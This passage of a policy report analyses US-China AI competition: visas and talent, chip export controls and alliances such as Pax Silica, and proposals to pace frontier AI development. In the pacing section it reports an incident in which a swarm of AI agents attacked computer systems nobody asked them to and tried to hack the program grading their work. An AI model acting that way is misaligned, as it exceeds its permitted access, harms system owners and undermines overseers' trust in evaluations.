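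The department expects the new fee to raise $8.8 billion a year, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues proposed rule imposing $103K fee on cap-subject H-1B petitions*. That is almost exactly 85,000 times $103,265, so the estimate assumes that employers will still fill every place. This is hard to reconcile with the department's estimate, reported in Erickson Immigration Group's *DHS Proposes $103,265 Fee for H-1B Cap-Subject Petitions* (2026), that the fee would have a significant economic impact on about 76% of small employers filing these petitions.

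Neither fee should worry sprinters much. Spread over three years, $100,000 is about $33,000 a year, which is small next to what a frontier laboratory pays a leading researcher. The best researchers can also often get an O-1 visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability and has no cap. The fees fall mainly on smaller companies and ordinary engineers, who, according to Jeffrey Ding, spread a technology through an economy. A separate rule that weights the H-1B lottery towards well-paid jobs also puts them at a disadvantage.

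Evidence of the first fee's effects is thin. In February 2026 the research group TRAC forecast that fewer people would take part in the programme. Bloomberg reported in June that house prices in Collin County, a Dallas suburb popular with Indian engineers, had fallen 9% from 2025, compared with 4% across the metropolitan area. Alphabet has moved to expand in India, which keeps the engineers working for an American company but takes them out of the American labour market. None of this shows how many AI researchers the United States has lost, and the fee's effects will be hard to separate from those of the new lottery rule, which came at about the same time.

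### Students, grants and China's offers

AI researchers tend to stay in the country where they get their graduate degree, according to MIT Technology Review's report on the 2022 tracker. In a long race, decisions about student visas therefore matter more than decisions about work visas.

The US government has been inconsistent about admitting Chinese students. From 2018 they faced long delays in renewing visas, and officials discussed banning them altogether. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields. By August Trump was talking about welcoming 600,000 Chinese students. An applicant choosing between doctoral programmes in Pittsburgh and Beijing has to guess which policy will apply for the next five years.

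Universities also need money to pay doctoral students. The National Science Foundation funds much of America's university research in computer science, and the White House asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget by more than half for fiscal year 2026. Congress rejected most of the cut, but departments unsure of their grants will admit fewer students in the meantime. Some states have also limited the hiring of foreign workers. In January 2026 the governor of Texas barred public universities from sponsoring new H-1B workers without written permission from a state commission.

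China has recruited scientists from abroad for years, most famously through the Thousand Talents programme, which offered returning researchers high pay and their own laboratories. In 2025 it added the K visa, which lets foreign science and technology graduates move to China without a job offer. The K visa matters in the competition for Indians and other foreigners, since Chinese citizens don't need a visa to go home. There is no good evidence yet on how many people have used it.

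China's own universities and companies probably matter more than any recruitment scheme. Chinese universities now offer about 2,000 AI degree programmes. Ten years ago Chinese researchers had few places to do frontier work at home. Now they can do it in their own language at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

### Screening for spies

A government that admits Chinese researchers risks letting in some who will steal technology. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while working secretly with Chinese companies. Nobody knows how common such theft is, because undetected cases don't appear in court records.

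Screening also has drawbacks, for which there is somewhat more evidence. Sheehan and Zhuang describe a series of prominent indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed on further investigation. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt the US government had racially profiled them. Several engineers described customs officers seizing and searching electronic devices. More Chinese-born researchers in many fields have been leaving the United States.

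It is much harder to show that screening caused the departures. Over the same years, the pandemic closed borders, flights between the two countries fell by more than 70%, and China's AI industry became a far better employer. The 87% who stayed in Carnegie's sample lived through all of this, so suspicion seems to have driven out few established AI researchers. If suspicion has done harm, it has more likely deterred students from coming, and those students are very hard to count.

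The dilemma is worst for sprinters, who want to hire the best people immediately and protect the most dangerous secrets. Excluding everyone with a Chinese degree would have removed 38% of the leading researchers at American institutions in 2022, including many who are now American citizens. It would also miss spies without Chinese degrees. Theodore Hall, who was born in New York, gave Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union.

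A laboratory would do better to limit which employees, whatever their nationality, can copy a model's weights or see its most valuable methods. These limits would slow the work somewhat, but they would also help protect against hackers who steal an employee's password. In a long race, most of the people America needs will be putting commercial models to use at insurers and in factories, where there is little worth stealing and no good reason to screen by nationality.

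### When AI does the research

If Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, whether a government should still compete for researchers depends on how much of the work is left for people.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, and AI takes over three-quarters of their work and does it in almost no time. The researchers can then spend all their hours on the remaining quarter, so the laboratory produces four times as much. Losing one researcher still reduces output by 1%, but the lost output is now four times as large as before. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the work, the loss is ten times as large. A researcher's value falls only when AI can also do the remaining work, and then it falls very quickly.

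This assumes that people's time is the bottleneck. If everyone is waiting for chips to finish experiments, an extra researcher adds less, though one who is good at choosing experiments could still save a lot of compute. Partial automation probably makes the best researchers more valuable and junior ones less so, which supports the sprinters' preference for elite visas over broad recruitment.

AI workers also make a defector more dangerous, because a researcher who has learned to direct thousands of them could teach a Chinese laboratory to do the same without taking any files. China's shortage of chips would limit how many the laboratory could run.

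Sprinters who expect full automation in 2027 or 2028 should therefore concentrate on keeping the researchers the country already has, because a student admitted now would graduate too late. If full automation comes in 2040, Erdil's median date, the United States has time to train two more generations of doctoral students, and during most of that period each of them could be more valuable than a researcher is today.

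## Choosing partners abroad

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. TSMC uses machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and most of the fast memory beside each chip comes from South Korea. The effectiveness of an American ban on selling chips or chip-making machines to China therefore depends on other governments.

A chip factory needs many types of machine and can't run if any type is missing. Withholding one type is therefore enough to hold China back, provided that every company making it refuses to sell. Withholding extreme ultraviolet machines was fairly simple, because ASML is the only maker and only the Dutch government had to agree. Withholding the machines that etch circuits into silicon is harder. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with the American companies Lam Research and Applied Materials, so if the United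 States acts alone, Tokyo Electron can fill China's orders.

Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own export rules nine to eleven months after the American controls of October 2022. In the first half of 2024, China still accounted for 49% of machine sales by value at ASML, the Dutch chip-equipment maker. Most of those machines were older models that the rules allowed. The Dutch would put that trade at risk if they matched every American restriction. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues that Europe, despite having ASML, bargains poorly over these restrictions because it has no coherent chip policy.

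The Gulf states offer money and electricity, which American data centres need more of. India offers engineers, researchers and a market of 1.4 billion people.

### What each position wants from allies

Sprinters need allies mainly to enforce the chip embargo. They worry less about keeping allies happy for decades, because they expect AGI to give Washington lasting leverage over everyone. Webster suggests that a sprinting government could protect itself against an AGI bubble by getting allies to share the cost, loosening chip controls on the Middle East and encouraging data centres abroad. He concedes that this could give Chinese companies access to the chips. That is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks the embargo decides the race, since every foreign data centre would have to be guarded against such access.

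In a long race, the United States needs suppliers and customers it will still have in 2045. Webster would start with traditional allies and then cultivate "swing powers" in the Middle East, Africa and elsewhere. He wants South Korea, Japan and Taiwan to help with batteries for vehicles and drones that run AI on board. He also warns against tariffs on AI goods from trusted partners, because such tariffs raise American companies' costs and can divert trade in ways that help China get the technology.

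Webster thinks India may be the most valuable partner. Drexel agrees that it is indispensable, but his reason is that it is better equipped than the United States to offer poorer countries AI at a price and in a form that suits them. Indian companies would probably have to build these products on American or Chinese models, so the benefit to Washington depends on which they choose. The United States has sent them mixed signals. In August 2025 the Trump administration raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50%, and a month later it announced the $100,000 fee for H-1B workers, most of whom are Indian.

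Sceptics doubt that allied chip controls are worth the effort, because they hope China will waste money on AI. By the same logic, they should not worry much about foreign investment in American data centres, because foreign investors, such as a sovereign wealth fund in Abu Dhabi, would bear some of the losses if the boom ended badly.

Since January 2025, Washington has tried three ways of organising these partners:

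| | AI Diffusion Rule | American AI Exports Program | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begun | January 2025 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
| Method | Licences and limits on chips, by country | Federal help for companies that sell complete AI packages | Non-binding declarations, working groups and joint projects |
| What partners get | Chips, up to a limit for most countries | A working system and help paying for it | Investment and easier trade in AI goods |
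| What partners give | Security guarantees | Business for American companies | Promises to protect technology and rely less on risky suppliers |
| Closest position | Sprint | Long race | Long race |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week, dividing the world into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy practically none. Every other country was in the middle tier.

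Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined total processing performance of 790 million from 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, or 22,000 of the newer B200s. The B200s would need about 44 megawatts of electricity. India had the same limit as Luxembourg. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per customer per year didn't count towards the limit, and a company that met strict security standards could apply for a separate, larger allowance.

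The rule also limited where American cloud companies could build. To use the easiest licensing route, they had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. At most a quarter could be outside top-tier countries, and at most 7% in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million chips could therefore have put no more than 70,000 in Malaysia. A sprinter would like this design because it keeps the largest training clusters where Washington can protect them.

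Governments in the middle tier were unhappy, and some were American allies. The tier included Israel, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, although goods are supposed to move freely within it. The European Commission objected that selling chips to all EU members was in America's own interest. Nvidia and Microsoft warned that the limits would send customers to China.

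On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". According to Morrison Foerster, the department promised a replacement but left exporters unsure which parts of the rule still applied. The formal repeal in November 2026 removed most of the rule, including its controls on the weights of advanced closed models.

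The rule never took effect, so nobody knows whether its limits would have reduced smuggling. The objections show that ranking countries publicly has diplomatic drawbacks. Washington could have applied the same security standards to individual data centres without ranking Poland as less trustworthy than Spain.

### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration wanted to sell more American AI abroad. Its executive order of 23 July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that include chips and data centres, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Each proposal names the target countries and the federal help the companies want. The proposals that the Commerce Department selects can get government loans and loan guarantees,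 equity investment, insurance against political risk, and money for feasibility studies.

The programme follows David Sacks's idea of winning market share and addresses a real problem. A health ministry in a poor country can't easily assemble chips, models and software from five American suppliers, but Huawei can offer much of this in one contract. Cheap loans also matter to a buyer that can't pay for a data centre upfront.

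A complete package is less attractive to customers who want only part of it. A government may want Nvidia's chips but prefer a free model it can run itself. It may also fear that Washington will one day cut off the whole system. The subsidies make sales a poor measure of success, because a country that takes an American package only for the cheap loan may switch when the loan ends.

### The deal with the United Arab Emirates

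President Trump was in the Gulf the week his administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. On 15 May 2025, he and the UAE's president announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 GW of power. Reuters reported that under the preliminary terms, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. A fifth of them would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE.

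A year's imports would use about 1 GW, so filling the campus would take five years at that rate. Each year's chips would have the computing power of more than a million H100s, or about 40% of ChinaTalk's central estimate of China's total computing power. If a tenth of those chips ended up serving Chinese companies, the companies would gain about half as much computing power in one year as they got from all their H20 imports.

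The Commerce Department has released chips more slowly than those terms suggest. In November 2025 it allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, about a third of the company's share for one year. That was still roughly 60% more computing power than the Diffusion Rule's three-year limit for the whole country. G42 could have exceeded that limit only by qualifying for the separate allowance.

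In return, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to America's, keep American technology from being diverted, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home. The Commerce Department made G42's licence conditional on meeting security and reporting requirements. G42 had already given up its Chinese investments and agreed to remove Huawei equipment, which helped it win a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in April 2024.

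David Sacks argued that smuggling from such a site would be easy to catch, because the server racks are enormous and an inspector can count them. Counting did reveal that chips were missing from Megaspeed's sites, but only after they had been removed. It doesn't help against remote access, because it doesn't show who is using the racks. The November 2026 rule on renting covers remote access, since its limit is less than 1% of what G42 may buy.

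For a sprinter, the deal provides electricity and money quickly, and American companies would hold four-fifths of the chips. But those companies would be storing valuable model weights abroad, within range of Iranian missiles. In a long race the deal looks better, since a rich country has given up Huawei equipment and has a reason to stay with American suppliers. But the chips will already be in Abu Dhabi if either side breaks its promises.

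### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace", is a State Department initiative to secure everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and shipping. Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed the initiative's first declaration with the United States on 12 December 2025, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Qatar, the UAE and India joined in early 2026. Finland, Norway, the Philippines and Sweden followed in the spring.

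By late 2026 the group included 26 countries, among them the United States, and the EU as a separate member. The other members are Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Italy, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama, Paraguay and Portugal. Taiwan, which makes the chips, takes part only as an observer.

France was among the loudest critics of the EU's membership in Pax Silica and described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. The European Commission replied that the declaration was a political statement with no legal force. That answers the fear of American control, but it also means Washington can't hold any member to its promises.

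Pax Silica's members have mostly produced further declarations and plans. A June 2026 summit brought $50 million in American assistance, a platform called Pax Pass to speed up trade in valuable AI goods, and a training programme with Stanford University, as IANS (2026) reported in *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*. Nearly three dozen countries also signed a statement that favours growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

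Ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), it covers sensitive technologies that could give a hostile country a military or economic advantage, and infrastructure such as ports, power grids and communications. The signatories want each country to enforce its own protections more strongly, and plan five working groups to coordinate policy. The Netherlands did not sign, but Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, relays a Bloomberg report that it would do so within days, along with Germany and Sweden.

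There is less evidence of spending. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. The public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0, and the outlet could not confirm that anyone had won the contract. The full $250 million would be about 2% of the cost of the chips in a one-gigawatt campus.

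The largest physical project is a 4,000-acre industrial hub in New Clark City in the Philippines, where tens of thousands of people protested in November. Maxwell reports that more than 70 organisations have joined a network against the project. They fear that it will displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people and strain local water and electricity supplies. The government estimates that the hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, roughly the household use of 600,000 people at 150 litres each. A Philippine official also said that Washington had asked for American law to apply in the zone, though Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, said his remarks had been taken out of context. Pax Silica can last for decades only if the people who live beside its factories tolerate them, and the promise of "trusted supply chains" gives farmers in Tarlac little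 reason to do so.

### Licences for friends

*Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025) counted Singapore among Washington's most trusted AI partners when Pax Silica began. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. The next day, the Commerce Department filed its rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

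All five countries had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier. The administration rejected that rule for insulting partners, but has now brought back part of it for these five, without a fixed limit on chips. It had reason to worry about chip smuggling and rental in South-East Asia. But Malaysia had tried to cooperate by requiring permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025, and it now faces the same requirement as its neighbours.

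The exemption for American companies also affects who can buy chips. Microsoft can generally bring chips into its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian phone company needs one. This is consistent with the drive to sell American AI if American cloud services count as exports. But it works against the Exports Program when a customer wants to own the data centre, as governments worried about depending on a foreign company often do.

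Quick licensing decisions would ease much of this conflict. The requirement is mostly paperwork if a buyer that accepts inspections can get a licence in a few weeks, but if it takes a year, the buyer will look for other suppliers and the delay will have helped China.

### China's competing offer

Huawei can't yet replace Nvidia abroad, because it doesn't make enough chips even for China. But Chinese open-weight models are free, and developers all over the world already build on them. A foreign government that runs one on its own computers doesn't need an American licence, and nobody in Beijing can switch it off.

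Drexel adds that Chinese companies have a price advantage in building AI infrastructure in poorer countries, and that some of their "smart city" systems include surveillance tools. Chinese regulations require AI to "uphold core socialist values". A developer can retrain an open-weight model to remove some of the censorship, but a small town's IT department probably won't.

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led rival to Pax Silica. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Washington's response, a leaked State Department letter warning 35 countries that they can't belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. Kazakhstan had already joined both, and China replied that forcing countries to choose would hold back progress everywhere, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum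 to Countries in AI Race* (2026). After the San Francisco Declaration, the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily called Pax Silica an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

The demand makes sense for secrets, because a country that shares chip designs with China is a poor place to send them. It makes less sense for everyday AI. A hospital in Kazakhstan could run Alibaba's Qwen on Nvidia chips rented from Amazon, and American companies would earn most of the money. If Washington made Kazakhstan pick one side for everything, those companies might lose the business because the hospital used a free Chinese model.

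China's offer has also become less dependable. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover running restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Already public technology would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

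A foreign company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep it whatever Beijing decides, but can no longer be sure of getting the next one. This gives American sellers an opportunity, though a limited one while their own government is also adding licence requirements. They could improve their chances by releasing good open-weight models, which the White House already encourages. Sprinters would object if those models were near the frontier, since China could download them too.

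### How to tell when an alliance policy is failing

Whether partners take steps that cost them money is a better guide to their commitment than how many sign a declaration, which costs them nothing. For the chip embargo, the main test is whether the Netherlands and Japan block sales that their companies could legally make today. If China buys more Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines and its output of advanced chips rises a year or two later, the embargo is failing.

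Officials can use electricity consumption as a rough check on whether chips sent to a partner are running there. A country that imports 100,000 Blackwell chips should need about 200 megawatts of extra power within a year or so. If its data centres are using only 50 megawatts more, up to 75,000 of the chips are in storage, are waiting for a grid connection or have gone elsewhere. This check can't detect Chinese companies using the chips remotely, so officials also need the data centres' customer records.

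Cost-sharing with the Gulf has its own warning signs. The data centres the UAE promised in the United States might never be built, or G42's share of the chips might grow well beyond a fifth. Either would mean the United States was supplying scarce chips without getting the money or control it had bargained for.

In a long race, the best evidence of whether the policy works will come from customers who can choose freely. If banks and hospitals in India, Brazil and Indonesia keep paying for American models after the subsidies end, the policy is working. They may well rent American chips to run Chinese models instead, in which case only the hardware half of the policy has succeeded. Partners may also start paying extra for chips or cloud services that Washington can't cut off, because they have seen one set of American rules announced, abandoned and partly revived in less than two years, and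 a data centre takes much longer than that to recover its cost.

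## Deciding whether to slow down and whether to negotiate

A country seven months ahead of China in AI could use four of those months to check that its newest AI is safe and still arrive first. None of Webster's camps plans to deliberately use up part of a lead this way. People who want to do so share the sprinters' forecast that very powerful AI is near, and usually their wish to keep chips from China, but they think going too fast could be as bad as coming second. Aschenbrenner suggested something similar in 2024, when he hoped America could "cash in" part of a two-year lead. In 2026 the lead is a matter of months, which leaves much less time for safety checks.

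Supporters use the term "pacing" for slowing gains in AI capability, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter in which they asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. They asked only for the ability to slow down, which is a smaller request than a slowdown. Nearly 1,400 people had signed by mid-September, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026).

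### Amodei's plan

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm that was just as disobedient could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

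He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to reveal much about how a dangerous one might behave. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers can study those problems directly. He writes that an extra year or two for that work could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

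1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.
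2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Competition law is an obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel, so governments would have to help.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

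Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making machines, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. These controls would support a slowdown, because the slower China moves, the longer America can wait. The Commerce Department restricted remote access two months later.

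### A wait before each model builds the next

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejects a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities.

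The new idea is to limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer. For example, a company that had just finished its fourth model would have to keep using its third to develop the fifth until the wait was over, but it could still use the fourth for safety research.

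Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and could delay it further if Amodei is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved. Investors did not seem alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day.

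In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculates that if six more generations of Claude take AI beyond human control, six waits of 14 days would postpone disaster by only 84 days. He thinks a company that believes it might destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against stopping unilaterally, but several other writers agree with Häggström.

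A company that waits alone gives up its own lead but hardly reduces America's. The best American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic stood still, OpenAI or Google would soon have the most advanced model, and China would be about as far behind as before. Waiting alone would also do little for safety, since another company would then have the most dangerous model. For the same reason, Leicht thinks that if even one major developer refused to join an agreement, the risk would be almost as great as with no agreement.

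### What waiting would cost

If every American company waits, the country does spend its lead. The simplest way to estimate the cost is to assume that American progress stops during each wait:

*lead left = lead at the start − (number of waits × length of each wait × China's pace during the waits)*

China's pace is 1 if it continues at its usual pace and 0 if it stops too. The US lead averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the middle of Amodei's range is a wait of 75 days for each generation of models. Three generations would use up 225 days, or 7.4 months, so China would end up slightly ahead if it kept its usual pace.

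| American lead at the start | China's pace during the waits | Position after three waits of 75 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Usual | China 3.4 months ahead |
| 7 months | Usual | China 0.4 months ahead |
| 7 months | Half | United States 3.3 months ahead |
| 7 months | China waits just as long | United States 7 months ahead |
| 10 months | Usual | United States 2.6 months ahead |

The first and last rows show how much depends on measuring the lead correctly. Public models suggested a gap of about four to eight months in mid-2026, but the gap between laboratories' in-house models could be closer to ten months.

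If much of China's progress comes from copying American models, China might slow down while American companies wait, because its laboratories would run out of new models to copy. Half its usual pace is an illustrative figure. The slowdown also depends on what the rule covers. Amodei's waiting period restricts how a company uses its own model in research, but not whether it sells access. If a company sold access to a new model during the wait, a Chinese laboratory could use it for the same research that its maker had to postpone. An American waiting rule should therefore also cover public release, at least to customers who do AI research.

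Chip controls could also offset some of the time lost to waiting. If a chip shortage held China to four-fifths of the American pace, the United States would gain about 2.4 months a year, roughly enough for one 75-day wait, but three such waits a year would still shrink its lead.

The simple sum probably exaggerates the delay, because American researchers would keep working during the 75 days with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a computer model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The 60-day rule therefore caused about as much delay as two complete 60-day halts, however many generations it covered.

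Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's modelling to estimate the effects on earlier milestones. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If the second delay affected American companies but not China, a seven-month American lead would shrink to between two and three and a half months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that companies apply the wait even to small improvements. By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

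If waiting hardly slows America down, it also gives developers little extra time to make AI safe. Amodei hopes for a year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide it. Even if progress stopped completely during each 75-day wait, gaining a year would take about five waits, and a year is longer than the whole American lead on most estimates. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing could give developers this time without sacrificing the lead. That is possible only if China also slows down or the lead first becomes much longer.

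Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than any American lead would last, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would have America pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince Beijing that it is serious, and negotiate hard. If Beijing seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume research, but only as fast as America needed to avoid losing.

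Someone who thinks a few months of safety work would help can estimate whether the delay is worth the risk of coming second. Suppose that at full speed the United States has a 90% chance of building superintelligence first and an 80% chance of controlling what it builds. The chance of both is 72%. If waiting raised the chance of control to 90%, the delay would be worthwhile as long as the chance of being first stayed above 80%. This calculation assumes that losing to China and losing control of AI are equally bad. A planner who thinks a rogue superintelligence would be worse than a Chinese one should accept a longer wait.

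Waiting would set back a long-race strategy much less than a sprint. Hospitals and insurers could keep adopting the models already on sale while laboratories waited, and a delay of a few months hardly matters in a contest that lasts decades. Sceptics would see little need for a rule against AI that builds itself, but they would lose little by accepting one. Waiting would disadvantage almost only people who expect the contest to be decided in the next few years, who also have the most reason to fear losing control of AI.

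### Rules that cost money instead of time

Most safety rules do not require anyone to delay their work. Scott Alexander argues that such rules would reduce the United States' lead over China very little, because it has far more computing power and the rules would add only slightly to the cost of building a model.

In March 2025, the United States had about five times as much computing power as China in known AI supercomputers. If safety tests and paperwork used up 1% of American computing power, that advantage would fall only to 4.95 times. At the pace Aschenbrenner estimated, 1% of compute is worth about three days of algorithmic progress, and even 10% is worth only about five weeks.

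Officials who worry that safety tests will let China win the race should worry more about chip sales, which could matter more by the same measure. If American customers bought a million H200s, China might buy 500,000. Those chips would raise China's computing power about 18% above ChinaTalk's central estimate, equivalent to nearly two months of progress.

Alexander's argument is convincing for tests, published safety plans and embedded evaluators. It leaves out the time that scarce researchers might spend explaining their work to evaluators instead of doing it. It also doesn't cover a waiting period or a government veto, because a company can't make up for a month's delay by buying 1% more chips.

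### Replies from Washington and Beijing

Two days after the September essay, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that America had to stay ahead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, relays Johnson's and Bessent's replies from Reuters.

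Johnson responded to Amodei as if he had proposed a moratorium, but Amodei opposes one too. Johnson's concern about China still applies to a long enough delay, but it is a poor objection to embedded evaluators, which hardly reduce the US lead.

On 29 September the White House and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei, more generously, writes that the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Reuters reported that in early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States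 far behind China.

Amodei's November outline met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", Terry wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rich company can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a struggling one. But the outline covers only companies at or near the frontier, so it exempts most start-ups. The waiting period would also hurt the leading company most, because it would be holding back the best model.

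Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper efforts to govern AI globally. Chinese commentators pointed to the chip controls. Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, said Amodei accepted that slowing AI would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, predicted that no company would really slow down, because they all want others to do so while they keep running.

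Xiang has found a real weakness in Amodei's plan to negotiate with China while "holding the line" on export controls, since America would not be offering chips in return for restraint. America could offer to slow its own companies, and both countries would be safer from an AI that nobody controls. That might persuade a Chinese government that feared such an AI, but Beijing's public statements show little sign of that fear. Singer thinks Beijing's reaction reflects the current rivalry and might change once Chinese companies see alarming behaviour in their own models. This is plausible, because incidents at American laboratories helped persuade Amodei himself.

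The terms of a deal would also determine whether the United States keeps its lead. If both countries had to wait 75 days after each new model, China would stay seven months behind for as long as the deal lasted, which gives it a reason to refuse. If both instead agreed to stop at a certain level of ability until they could show that going further was safe, the Americans would reach that level first and China would catch up while they waited. China should therefore prefer a common ceiling, while the United States should prefer equal waits. A compromise might let China catch up partway, but American negotiators would then have to explain to Congress why they had given up part of the lead.

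### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments have been talking about AI despite all this, though about narrower matters. President Xi Jinping visited Washington for three days in late September. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House announced two results on AI:

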